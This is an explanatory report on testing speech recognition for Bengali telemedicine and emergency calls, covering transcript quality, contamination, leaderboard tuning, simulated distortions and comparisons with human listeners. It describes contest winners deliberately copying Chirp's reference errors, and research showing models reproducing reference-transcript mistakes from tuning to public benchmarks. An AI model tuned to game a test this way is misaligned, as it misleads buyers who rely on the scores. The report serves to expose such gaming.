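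The OOD-Speech clips average 18 seconds and the telemedicine clips under 10, which is too short to show errors that build up over a long call. Splitting a recording can also create errors. *Robust Long-Form Bangla Speech Processing* (2026) found an average of 2.3 word errors at each split when the software split audio every 30 seconds, compared with 0.4 when it split at silences. Testers should keep some whole calls in the set and let the product split them as it would in use.

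Testers should put all the clips from one call in either the training set or the test set. Diaconu and colleagues kept all the clips from each broadcast in the same part of their data, but the same newsreaders could still appear in both training and test recordings.

### Transcribing and checking

The YouTube videos in OOD-Speech had no Bengali subtitles, so nine annotators transcribed the clips from scratch. A doctor and a final-year medical student transcribed the telemedicine calls.

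The team then looked for likely mistakes by comparing each human transcript with the output of a speech recognition model, Wav2Vec2, and calculating the character error rate (CER). If the CER was above 0.4, an annotator transcribed the clip again. If it was lower, an annotator checked the existing transcript and redid it if it was wrong. This took 221 hours, 121 for checking and 100 for transcribing again. Telemedicine was the slowest of the 17 sources, at about 21 seconds of work for each second of audio, twice the average.

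This is an efficient way to find missing sentences and badly timed clips, but it's weak at catching small errors that matter. If a transcriber hears "fifty" when the caller said "fifteen", the CER barely changes, and the clip gets only the quicker check. The team also appears to have included the same Wav2Vec2 model among the systems it tested, so that model's disagreements with the transcripts would have received more scrutiny than other systems' did, which could have helped its score slightly. Testers can avoid this by checking with a model they don't plan to test. They should also have someone fully retranscribe a random sample of the clips that seemed fine.

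Many teams save time by having a speech recognition system draft the transcripts. Diaconu and colleagues had Whisper write the drafts, 15 trained annotators correct them, and two annotators check each file. A tired annotator may leave a plausible wrong word in place, and the test then counts that error as correct for the system that wrote the draft.

Tabib and colleagues, who supplied the recordings for a 2026 Bengali transcription contest, say that people verified and corrected the subtitles they used as reference transcripts. But the winners, Tanvir, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), say in *ShobdoSetu* that the reference transcripts were the output of Google's Chirp. They deliberately kept Chirp's typical substitutions and omissions in their training data because matching Chirp would score better than transcribing the speech exactly.

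Their tuning cut the WER on the contest's public test from 34.8% to 16.75%. Afterwards they put together a small set of other Bengali audio, including canteen conversations, talk shows, songs and vlogs. On that set, tuning cut the WER only from 44.68% to 41.13%, and a less heavily tuned version did slightly better, at 40.92%. The winners attribute this to the model adapting too closely to drama and audiobooks. Learning patterns specific to Chirp may also have contributed.

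Language models aren't a safe substitute for human checkers either. When Tanvir and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to correct whole transcripts, it rewrote passages into grammatical text that didn't match the audio.

Even careful transcribers disagree, so two people should transcribe the same sample independently, and a third should settle the differences. Testers should calculate and publish the WER between the two original transcripts, because if they differ on 5% of words, a gap of one percentage point between two products may mostly reflect the transcribers' choices. Testers can also check facts on the hazard list against other records, such as the dispatch log for the address the crew went to and the prescription for the drug the doctor ordered.

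Some disagreements are only about style, and a written guide can settle most of them. Diaconu and colleagues describe a sentence about the minimum wage that the Romanian product Vatis transcribed correctly, but with a WER of 38.7% because it wrote the numbers as digits. They solved this by accepting more than one reference transcript per clip.

### Documenting the set

Each clip needs a record of its source, date, permission, transcribers and later corrections. Testers should also publish how they chose and excluded clips, and the totals for each source. Readers can then catch many mistakes by checking that the totals add up.

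OOD-Speech shows why this is worth doing. Its main table lists 21,314 different words across the 17 sources, but the counts for the individual sources add up to only 8,434. If both count the same thing, that is impossible, since combining sources can't create new words. A table in the supplement has other counts, which add up to 34,990. These could fit the total, since many words occur in several sources. For telemedicine, the main table has 406 different words and the supplement has 1,406. The numbers of clips also add up to 2,665 instead of 2,681. None of this changes the published error rates, but it affects some of the evidence that the test speech differs from the training speech.

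### Showing that the test speech differs from the training speech

Rakib and colleagues measured each clip with the Geneva features, a standard set of measurements that covers pitch, loudness and voice quality. They then mapped the clips in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tends to place similar clips close together. The training speech, the crowdsourced test speech and the speech from the 17 sources formed separate groups on the map. The test clips also had shorter pauses.

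The map is good evidence that the recordings sound different, but not that speech recognition software will make more errors on them. Differences in microphones and file compression can separate recordings on the map even if the people in them speak in the same way. The crowdsourced test speech also formed its own group, yet four of the five systems in the paper had their lowest WER on it. The fifth, Conformer-CTC, had a WER of 55% on the crowdsourced speech and 50% on readings of Puthi literature, an older genre of Bengali verse. t-SNE maps can also exaggerate gaps, and the distance between two groups on the map has no fixed meaning.

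The paper's evidence about wording is weaker. A similar map of the transcripts showed no clear separation between the sets. In the 17 sources, 28% of the distinct words never appeared in the training text, but neither did 22% of those in the crowdsourced test. Bengali nouns can take over 100 forms and verbs over 40, so many of the unseen words may be new forms of familiar ones.

The reported speaking rates are unreliable. The main table gives 149 words a minute for the 17 sources together and 134 for the training speech. Only one of the 17 sources is faster than 149, so that can't be their average. Dividing the average words per clip by the average clip length gives about 116 words a minute for both sets.

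All these comparisons use the OOD-Speech training set, but a commercial system such as Google's was trained on other data. To show that speech is unfamiliar to a particular model, testers should compare it with that model's own training data, if they can get it. If not, they can measure distance in the model's internal representations, as Atwany and colleagues did. Comparing two random halves of one source shows how much separation to expect by chance.

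### Bengali error rates in 2023 and since

The table shows the 2023 results for three of the five systems on some of the sources.

| Source | Clips | Hours | Whisper-small WER | Wav2Vec2 WER | Google WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced read speech | 4,872 | 9.84 | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| Audiobooks | 341 | 1.63 | 36% | 52% | 55% |
| Parliament | 210 | 0.95 | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| Sermons | 41 | 0.35 | 60% | 70% | 74% |
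| Advertisements | 61 | 0.39 | 60% | 80% | 89% |
| Telemedicine | 275 | 0.73 | 65% | 72% | 73% |

Whisper-small's WER rose from 0.25 on read speech to 0.65 on telemedicine, its worst source, though the telemedicine result comes from only 44 minutes of speech. Google's system did worst on advertisements, so the hardest source for one product may not be the hardest for another. Rakib and colleagues suspected that background music raised error rates, but the telemedicine calls have no music. The sources differ in too many ways to identify a cause. That requires tests that vary one condition at a time, as the benchmark WildASR does.

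These systems are old, and newer ones do better on some kinds of Bengali speech. *Multi-Level Embedding Conformer Framework for Bengali Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of 10.01% on a public Bengali collection and calls for future work on noisy recordings such as phone calls. On long recordings of drama and similar material, Tabib and colleagues measured WERs of 34.07% and 50.67% for two existing systems. *WhisperAlign* (2026) reached 27.00%, while the best system in *An Investigation Into Various Approaches For Bengali Long-Form Speech Transcription* (2026) reached 38.0% on the contest's private test.

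*Building and Evaluating a Synthetic Bengali Speech Resource for Telecom Customer Care* (2026) reports the lowest figure, 2.54%, but it comes from a test of whether computer-generated speech matched its script. According to the paper, this result doesn't show that the speech is suitable for every use.

None of these figures is for telemedicine calls, so they don't show how far the 65% has fallen. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Biomedical Data in Bengali Language* (2024) describes a medical system, but it was trained on short descriptions of symptoms and was weak on longer conversations. DocTalkBN has plenty of suitable audio, including 1,515 patient calls. However, Saha and colleagues report no speech recognition error rates, and their transcripts began as YouTube's automatic subtitles. Five reviewers checked for major errors, and only 36 transcripts went to another annotator for revision.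 Anyone using the calls to test speech recognition should first transcribe a sample from scratch.

### Grouping sources by difficulty

Diaconu and colleagues used Romanian news recordings for both training and testing, and 21 hours of Romanian audiobooks, films, children's stories and podcasts only for testing. Films were the hardest source for every system. Before any tuning, the large Whisper model had a word error rate of 27.3% on films. But it made fewer errors on stories (10.9%) and podcasts (11.7%) than on news from the channel ProTV (12.3%), so a source that looks unfamiliar isn't always harder.

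Tuning on the news recordings cut this model's WER on ProTV to 2.9%, but its WER rose to 31.7% on films and 14.0% on stories. A buyer who saw only the news results would have thought the model had improved on all kinds of speech.

*Vividh-ASR* (Juvekar, Manohar and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing public recordings in Hindi and Malayalam into four tiers meant to reflect increasing complexity. The paper tests several models, including IndicWhisper, which its developers had tuned mainly on read speech.

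| Tier | IndicWhisper WER, Hindi | IndicWhisper WER, Malayalam |
|---|---|---|
| A: studio reading | 16.2% | 33.0% |
| B: broadcast news | 11.6% | 33.1% |
| C: spontaneous speech | 39.9% | 66.1% |
| D: studio reading with added noise | 15.0% | 48.1% |

WER is much higher on spontaneous speech in both languages, and a test made only of read speech would have missed this. Adding noise to studio recordings does not replace testing on spontaneous speech. In Hindi, the noisy recordings had a lower WER than the clean ones. The noisy set probably contains easier sentences, since noise is unlikely to have improved recognition and the set is much smaller, at 3 hours against 12.5. Comparing clean and noisy versions of the same clips would avoid this problem.

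Tiers are easier to read than a list of 17 sources, but each tier mixes several difficulties. Tier C, for example, combines hesitations, background noise and cheap microphones. An emergency service would need its own tiers, with a separate one for distressed callers.

### When the test is already in the training data

A model trained on the test recordings or transcripts can score well without being good at the task. Public web audio is especially prone to this problem, called contamination. When Rakib and colleagues collected their YouTube videos, the videos had no Bengali subtitles for developers to scrape, but a model that learns from untranscribed speech could still have trained on the audio. The team has since published the clips with transcripts, so newer models may have trained on both.

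Sometimes the overlap between training and test data is openly documented. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) quotes the description of a 2024 model whose developer trained and evaluated it on the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set.

The text of a test set can leak into training data even when the recordings don't. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) searched the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, for the books read aloud in LibriSpeech's development and test recordings. The books it found contain 6,873 of the 11,126 development and test sentences, or 62%. Speech recognition software with a language model trained on those books may be able to use memorized text to complete a sentence when the audio is unclear.

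The best remedy is to use recordings made after the developer finished collecting training data. A service's own calls are also fairly safe if they have never left its systems, but testers should check whether a supplier received any during an earlier trial. If the test sends audio to a supplier's servers, the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping it or training on it. Open training data would make it easier to check whether a model was trained on the test recordings. The research institute Ai2 has released the data behind its OLMoASR models, so outsiders can search it for those recordings.

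### When developers tune to a known test

Developers can also adapt a model to a test without training on its recordings, for example by choosing training data that resembles the test or by keeping whichever version scores best on it. The pressure to do this is strong on public rankings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares more than 60 systems.

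Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, looked for signs of this in 11 open models. They began with VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, and used a panel of other models to find places where the reference transcript seemed wrong. They flagged possible errors in 40% of the clips they analysed, affecting about 3% of the words, then had people check a sample.

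In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of the 11 models also left it out. When the researchers generated the sentence in an imitation of the speaker's voice, five models still left it out. Only one did when the voice imitated a parliamentary speaker from a newer recording, and none did when the voice was a generic artificial one. The models could evidently recognize the words, but something about the sound of the original recording led some of them to repeat the transcript's mistake.

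The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the highest-scoring models still produced the missing number in roughly 30–40% of cases. Several models did this less often on new recordings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 11 models showed signs of tuning on at least one of four such checks, but different checks flagged different models. Hume AI, the company behind both pieces of work, runs its own private test, so it has an interest in showing that public ones fall short. But it has published the scripts and the models' raw output.

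Keeping recordings private is the usual way to stop developers from tuning their models to a test. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes adding about 30 hours of private English speech from two data suppliers. Hugging Face runs the models itself and publishes only averages across groups of recordings, so developers can't tune to one accent or supplier. Both suppliers also sell training data, and although Hugging Face asked them not to sell the test recordings, a developer could still buy similar ones. Using several suppliers reduces the advantage this gives but doesn't remove it.

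A hospital or ambulance service can do much the same on a smaller scale by giving suppliers one set of recordings to work with and keeping another sealed for the final decision. Suppliers learn something about the sealed set from every result, so the service should use it rarely and replace some of its recordings each year.

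## Finding out which conditions cause the errors

A test on natural sources can show that a system makes many errors on telemedicine calls, but not why, because those calls differ from audiobooks in too many ways. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) tests some languages on sentences read aloud and others on broadcasts or audiobooks, and acknowledges that this design can't show whether the language or the recording causes the difficulty. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) sorts real English recordings by subject, and the WER of Google's Chirp 3 ranges from 6.25% to 27.63% across 12 subjects. The harder subjects may have rarer words, faster speakers or worse microphones.

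The remedy is to change one thing about a recording and transcribe both versions. The speaker, the words and the reference transcript stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from the change:

ΔWER = WER on the changed recordings − WER on the originals

Recording the same people in two conditions also works, as with the 107 people who read the same text normally and in a whisper. Mansoor and colleagues, however, collected English dictations with different messages in each condition, so they compare systems within a condition but don't compare the conditions with each other.

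### Five changes to the same recordings

Tay and colleagues built part of the WildASR benchmark, released in March 2026, this way. They took read sentences and conversations from public collections in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, including 947 recordings in English. They then used a program to make copies with one change each, and seven systems transcribed them: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1.

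The table shows the English results. The last column is the median (middle value), calculated from the seven systems' figures.

| Change | What the program did | Conversation, average WER | Read sentences, average WER | Read sentences, median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left the recording as it was | 19.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Landline codec | Compressed the sound with G.711 | 20.5% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
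| Mobile codec | Compressed the sound with GSM | 22.9% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Distance | Simulated a microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres away | 26.0% | 15.8% | 6.5% |
| Overload | Flattened the top 40% of amplitude values | 30.6% | 15.6% | 8.5% |
| Echo | Simulated rooms where sound takes 0.4 to 1.6 seconds to die away | 31.9% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| Noise gaps | Inserted three or five short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 87.6% | 6.7% | 5.5% |

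The landline codec adds 0.6 points to the average WER for conversation, but 6.3 points for read sentences. Nearly all of the increase for read sentences comes from Qwen2-Audio, whose WER rose from 5.8% to 48.3%. None of the other six systems got worse by more than 0.6 points. Nova 2 similarly raises the averages for distance and overload, with WERs of 71.0% and 60.4% on read sentences, while no other system exceeded 12.6%. Buyers should check each product's figures, because the average may not describe any of them.

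Telephone speech is still hard to recognise, even though the codec effect is small. *Responsible ASR* (2026) tested open models, including Whisper Large V3, on recordings of customers and call-centre agents, and found a WER of around 28% in English. The WER was higher for customers, who often call from noisy places, than for agents in offices. The paper attributes the errors mainly to training on read speech with a wider range of frequencies than a phone line carries. WildASR's codec results suggest that, for most systems, the narrow frequency range explains few of the errors, so noise and conversational speech are likelier causes. However, a simulated codec doesn't reproduce the effects of weak signals or speakerphones.

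Tay and colleagues included the noise gaps to test how systems decide that somebody has stopped speaking. The gaps don't cover any words, and a human listener would wait for the next phrase. On Japanese and Korean conversation, the average CER rose to around 140%, so at least one system must have inserted more characters than it got right. The test exposes this weakness well, but the 87.6% figure doesn't predict performance on noisy calls, because a siren or a television usually continues underneath the speech.

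### Different speakers and short answers

WildASR's other conditions are less controlled. Nobody can turn an adult's recording into a real child's, so Tay and colleagues used separate collections of recordings for children, older people and accents, which makes some comparisons hard to interpret. All seven systems did far worse on older Mandarin speakers than on older English speakers. But the English speakers were 50 or over and their clips average about six seconds, while the Mandarin clips come from conversations among much older people and average about two seconds. The difference could come from the language, the speakers' ages, the style of speech or the length of the clips.

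A system's result on one of these test sets can be a poor guide to its result on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest WER of the seven systems on English-speaking children's speech, at 18.2%, but the highest CER on accented Mandarin, at 62.5%. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest CER on the same Mandarin recordings, at 7.5%, and the next lowest was 37.9%.

Short utterances were difficult for every system. On English clips of fewer than six words, which average 1.2 seconds, WER ranged from 38.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 73.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Between 20.5% and 38.5% of the transcripts contained a hallucination. For a clip of somebody saying "Yeah", one system returned a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio files. That counts as 16 errors against one spoken word, so a few such failures can noticeably raise the WER of a small test set.

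A caller's most important answers are often only one word long. In a real call, though, the software may also receive the surrounding speech, which could help it recognize the answer. Testers can check this by cutting one-word answers out of longer calls and comparing the transcripts of these clips with those of the same words in the whole call. If the errors disappear in the whole call, the problem is how the product splits the audio.

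### The wording of the instruction

Systems built on a large language model often need a written instruction, or prompt, along with the audio. Tay and colleagues wrote ten versions of a prompt asking for only a transcript of the speech. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with each one on the recordings of children, older people and accented speakers. In English, the wording made almost no difference, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points across the ten prompts. In Chinese, the standard deviation was 8.3 points for older people, 13.7 for accented speakers and 46.1 for children.

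These results come from only one model, and its settings allowed some randomness in the output. Running the same prompt ten times would show how much of the spread is due to chance. Still, a supplier can change a prompt in seconds without changing the model, and the customer may never hear about it. A service should ask suppliers to treat a new prompt as a new version of the product, and should rerun the test whenever the prompt changes.

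### How the worst recordings behave as conditions deteriorate

The average WER can rise slowly while the transcripts of some recordings become useless. To detect this, Tay and colleagues calculate the WER of each recording at every level of a distortion and find the 90th percentile, the value that one recording in ten exceeds. They plot this percentile against severity and use an algorithm to find the "elbow", where the curve begins to climb faster. In their example, they tested Qwen2-Audio on read English and Chinese speech with increasing echo, and the 90th percentile rose faster than the average. They suggest using the elbow as the limit on how much distortion a service accepts, or as the point at which the software should withhold the transcript.

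The elbow depends on the shape of the curve, so the error rate there may already be far too high. A service should first decide what error rate it can tolerate, and treat the elbow as an extra warning. The 90th percentile can also hide rarer, severe failures. If 94 of 100 calls are transcribed perfectly and the other six are lost entirely, the 90th-percentile error rate is zero. With enough recordings, testers can add the 99th percentile, or plot the percentage of calls with a critical error. To use any such limit on live calls, a service needs software that can estimate the distortion without a clean copy to compare against.

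Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026, *Mega-ASR*) noticed a different kind of threshold while training a model on badly distorted speech. Up to a WER of about 30%, most errors were confusions between words. Above that, the model began to drop or invent whole sentences. If other systems behave similarly, a rise from 25% to 35% could be much more dangerous than a rise from 5% to 15%.

They also tested some systems newer than those in WildASR, using speech with noise added at fixed signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). The SNR is how much stronger the speech is than the noise, in decibels, so at 0 dB they are equally strong. The table gives the WER for four of the systems.

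| System | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.96% | 3.41% | 8.47% | 23.97% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 2.17% | 3.93% | 12.55% | 34.71% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.64% | 6.15% | 20.56% | 62.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.52% | 18.49% | 24.48% | 55.78% |

GPT-4o Transcribe's WER is only slightly higher than Whisper's at 15 dB, but nearly twice as high at 0 dB. Newer systems aren't always better. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Whisper Large V3, a 2023 model, at every level. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-ASR on distorted speech, and the resulting model had the lowest WER at 0 dB, 19.80%.

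### A bank of artificial corruptions

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) covers 114 conditions, many more than WildASR. It starts mostly from clean recordings of audiobooks and TED talks. Programs then add noise and echo, change the speed and pitch, apply sound effects such as chorus and tremolo, or make adversarial attacks, which are small disturbances computed to make a model fail. The benchmark scores each condition by the same difference as ΔWER. Of the models tested, Whisper was the most robust on average, and larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had much more training data.

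Testing with a wide range of changes to the audio is a good way to look for weaknesses that nobody suspected, and testers can use the published scripts to make these changes to their own recordings.

However, the bank has limitations that matter for emergency calls. It adds environmental noise only at 10 to 40 dB, but the systems in Xie and colleagues' tests deteriorated most below 10 dB. It also makes most of its changes to carefully recorded, fluent speech, whereas WildASR's noise gaps harmed recognition most in conversation. For dinner parties and meetings, Shah and colleagues use real recordings and subtract the WER on audiobooks, so the difference again combines the effects of noise, distance and register. A service should also ignore the average over all the conditions, because it includes effects such as tremolo that won't occur in its calls.

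### Synthetic voices and simulated noise

Synthetic speech would make controlled tests much easier, because a program can read any sentence in any voice, but Tay and colleagues conclude that such tests can underestimate failures. They compared their recordings of English-speaking children with synthetic child voices reading the same transcripts. Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

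This result comes from only one recogniser and one speech generator. The real recordings may also have been made in noisier rooms with poorer microphones, so the gap of 18 points may not all come from how children speak. But the gap is large enough that a service shouldn't accept good results on synthetic voices as evidence that a product will understand real children.

Real speech with simulated noise is a better substitute for real noisy conditions. CHiME-4, a standard test set, includes both real noisy recordings and speech with noise added afterwards. Ten of the 11 existing systems in Xie and colleagues' comparison had a higher WER on the simulated part. Qwen3-ASR's WER was 6.11% on the simulated part and 4.66% on the real part. Here the simulation seems to have made recognition harder than it is in real noise, perhaps because people in noisy places raise their voices and speak more distinctly.

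Xie and colleagues chose simulation because collecting enough real recordings would have cost too much. Training on simulated distortions also helped with real ones. In the hardest room of VOiCES, a set of recordings from distant microphones, their model had a WER of 15.13%, compared with 19.18% for Qwen3-ASR.

The dispute is therefore mostly about synthetic voices. They are still useful for testing vocabulary. If the software can't transcribe a street name that a synthetic voice pronounces clearly, the phone line isn't the cause. But getting the name right in that test is only weak evidence that the software would transcribe a frightened caller correctly.

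### Comparisons with human listeners

Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7%, which Tay and colleagues take as proof that the speech is clear enough and the software is at fault. But they had already discarded recordings that people couldn't understand, which partly explains the low rate. They also don't say how many people listened, whether the listeners could replay the clips, or how well they did in each condition.

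In a Dutch study, by contrast, speech recognition systems performed about as well as native listeners and sometimes better. Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, compared the two on Flemish speech and on the speech of Dutch children and older adults. The best system was Google Telephony, a model for phone speech.

*Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026), a thesis from the same group, describes one such experiment, in which twenty adults each transcribed 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11. The adults' WER was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a research model trained on Dutch. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 40 sentences are too few to establish that people and software are equally accurate. Based on the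 thesis's figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between people and Google runs from about 2 points in favour of people to about 9 points in favour of Google.

The two sets of results differ more in the human scores than in the machine scores. The systems' WERs on children's speech were 18.2% to 29.4% in English and 12.8% to 18.5% in Dutch. The human error rates were 4.7% on WildASR as a whole and 17.6% on the Dutch children's speech.

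Part of the reason is that Huisman's listeners could play each clip only once and didn't hear the surrounding conversation. In a trial run, one person's WER fell from 20.4% with one hearing to 13.7% when they repeated the test with up to three, though already knowing the sentences would have helped. The Dutch clips were also easier for software than much of WildASR. Huisman left out clips that had fewer than five words or were hard to hear over background noise, and didn't distort or cut off the rest. In the joint study, the choice of test clips also influenced the conclusions.

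Software can also transcribe noisy speech better than people on average, yet still fail in ways that no person would. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed English recordings with noise at −2.5 to 10 dB, with replays allowed. Their word accuracy (100% minus WER) was 85.6%, compared with 94.1% for Whisper Large v3 Turbo and 95.0% for Nvidia's Parakeet. But these averages cap each clip's WER at 100% so that a few extreme failures don't dominate. In a larger test, Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating phrases, and its WER on the worst recording was over 2,000%.

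Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, measure the SNR at which a listener or a system gets half the words right. This measure, taken from hearing tests, makes listeners and systems easier to compare because it puts both on one scale.

For a service, the useful comparison is with the people who do the job now, under their working conditions. A call-taker usually hears an answer once, like the Dutch listeners, but knows the question and can ask again. A typist can replay the recording. The kind of error also matters, because a reader is more likely to notice a gap than a plausible wrong word. Huisman's listeners left out many more words than the systems did, possibly because people write nothing when they are unsure, whereas software usually writes its best guess.

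### What only real recordings contain

Controlled changes to a recording can't reproduce real distress. A program can raise the pitch of a calm recording or speed it up, but the caller still breathes normally and speaks in the same orderly sentences. Somebody watching a relative collapse may sob, repeat themselves, shout to another person or drop the phone, and each of these changes both the words and the sound. Researchers can't ethically put people through this, and actors may not reproduce it well. Evidence on shouted and emotional speech therefore has to come largely from real calls or imperfect substitutes.

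Conditions also occur together in real calls. A caller in a burning house may be frightened, coughing and standing under a smoke alarm. Xie and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of two to five distortions, and Qwen3-ASR's average WER on the resulting collection was 35%, even though they had removed every clip with a WER above 70%. To see whether two conditions make each other worse, testers can calculate

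interaction = WER(both) − WER(first only) − WER(second only) + WER(neither)

If noise gaps are one condition and conversation is the other, WildASR's averages give 87.6 − 6.7 − 19.9 + 4.1, or about 65 points. This figure is rough because the conversations and the read sentences are different recordings. WildASR leaves out overlapping speakers and the errors that arise when software transcribes live.

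Ayllon and colleagues tested 40 systems, including newer ones such as Scribe v2 and Nova-3, on real clips that they had sorted into sets for accent, emotion, background noise and conversation. Sorting clips this way can show which system does best on emotional speech, but not how much of the error comes from the emotion, because the calm and emotional clips also have different speakers and words.

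Testers should therefore begin by collecting the service's own recordings of calls with critical errors and noting what those calls have in common, such as a speakerphone or a siren. Each common feature is a possible cause. To test one, they can add it to clear calls from the same service, at the strength they measured in the real calls, and see whether the same errors appear. If not, the cause may be a combination of conditions, or something that the simulation leaves out. Playing clear recordings down a real phone line is a useful compromise between simulation and real calls, since it keeps the words fixed but uses the actual network.

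Making more copies of a recording doesn't add new speakers or sentences. WildASR's 3,788 English clips with noise gaps are four versions of each of 947 recordings. When testers calculate a confidence interval for ΔWER, they should treat all versions of a recording, and any other clips from the same call, as one group.

The same method can test a proposed fix. De Oliveira and colleagues ran their noisy recordings through five noise-reduction programs. This raised the word accuracy of QuartzNet, an old recogniser, from 58.2% to as much as 72.7%, but lowered that of Whisper Large v3 Turbo from 94.1% to between 77.9% and 91.4%, depending on the program. Human listeners also did worse on every cleaned-up version. The program that led to the worst transcripts scored highest on one automatic measure of sound quality, so a service that chose a program by that measure could get more errors than with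 no noise reduction.

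## What tests show about emergency calls

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure covers every kind of AI and includes centres that are only evaluating it, so the share using AI to transcribe live calls is probably much smaller. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks, including call transcription.

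Emergency services have adopted AI for handling calls, but there is little public evidence about its accuracy. A guide for 911 directors from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, recommends AI for transcribing audio, among other tasks, based on four site visits and 14 interviews. The success it highlights is a fall in non-emergency calls of up to 40% at one centre, which measures workload rather than accuracy. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

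The best evidence would come from recordings of real callers. People acting out emergencies are a weaker substitute, and computer-generated voices are weaker still.

### Recordings of real callers

Published word error rates for real calls to 911, 112, 119 or 995 are very scarce. Emergency services routinely record their calls, but the recordings are hard to use for research because callers give names, addresses and medical details, often about somebody else, and can't give meaningful consent during an emergency. A voice can also identify someone after an editor has removed the name. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, describe real recordings of emergency medical work as "still very rare" and want future tests to use them, with informed consent and identifying details removed.

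Suppliers and ambulance services may have measured error rates privately, but a buyer can't check or compare unpublished figures. Trials of software that alerts dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest don't provide these error rates, because they measure whether staff recognise the arrest, not which words the software gets wrong.

CEMO contains 20 hours of real conversations between callers and agents at a French medical emergency centre. Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021), in *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, used it to test software that recognises emotion from the voice, so they report no WER. They trained and tested the same network design on CEMO and on IEMOCAP, a set of scenes improvised in English by ten actors. They calculated the percentage of clips it classified correctly in each emotion category, then averaged those percentages. Guessing among the four categories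 would score 25%. The network scored 63% on the actors and 45.6% on the real callers.

The experiment can't show that moving from actors to real emergencies caused the 17-point drop. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained a separate network on each collection, so no network trained on actors was tested on real callers. The languages also differ, and the CEMO clips are shorter and come from telephone audio. The emotion categories differ too, since CEMO has fear where IEMOCAP has sadness, and CEMO's "positive" category covers everything from amusement to relief. When the researchers kept only anger and neutral speech, which both collections have, the scores were 81.1% for the actors and 76.9% for the callers. Much of the 17-point drop may therefore come from the choice of categories.

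For speech recognition, CEMO is more useful as a description of what emergency calls contain. The caller clips that the researchers used have a median length of 1.1 seconds, about the same as the short English clips that every system in WildASR transcribed badly. The sound is often poor, and some calls have more than one caller. Annotators gave an emotion label to only about 30% of the segments, counting callers and agents together, so a test made entirely of screaming would misrepresent a call centre's work. A test made of audiobooks would also misrepresent it.

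Transcripts of real telephone speech from other health settings give some idea of what can go wrong. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* (2022) compared human and machine transcripts of telephone recordings from clinical settings. The human transcripts averaged 337 words and the machine transcripts 180, and the WER was 63%. For people who spoke into an app, the WER was 24%. Software has improved since then, and other differences between the two sets of recordings may explain part of the gap. Any new product is still worth testing for missing words, because a transcript that drops nearly half the words without marking the gaps can look like a short, complete answer.

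Police radio is also real emergency speech, though the speakers are trained staff who use codes. In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), off-the-shelf systems had most trouble with digits and with words such as "robert", a code word for the night shift. Models trained on police radio made fewer of these errors. Their most common mistakes included small words such as "a" and "the", which human transcribers also often got wrong. These custom models could also mark a passage as unintelligible, which the off-the-shelf Whisper and NeMo models could not, but the custom models often marked speech that was clear enough to transcribe. A service that wants software to leave a gap instead of guessing should check both whether it guesses at unintelligible speech and whether it leaves gaps where the speech is clear.

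### Shouting, distance and crying

BERSt, a public set of nearly four hours of English speech, separates some of the difficulties better than real calls can. For *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) had 98 professional actors record themselves at home on their own smartphones. Each actor received a random phrase, emotion and phone position, then spoke, shouted and screamed the phrase. They repeated this for 19 positions, from beside the face to the far side of a wall. Listeners labelled each of the 4,526 clips as shouted or not, because people in a pilot test had struggled to tell shouting from screaming.

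The five systems' WERs ranged from 29.55%, for Whisper turbo, to 76.21%. The table compares Whisper turbo with FastConformer Transducer, which is closer in design to many live transcription products.

| Recordings | Whisper turbo WER | FastConformer Transducer WER |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not shouted, phone near the body | 17.93% | 24.96% |
| All clips without shouting | 23.29% | 31.35% |
| All shouted clips | 37.39% | 52.28% |
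| Phone near the body | 22.44% | 33.68% |
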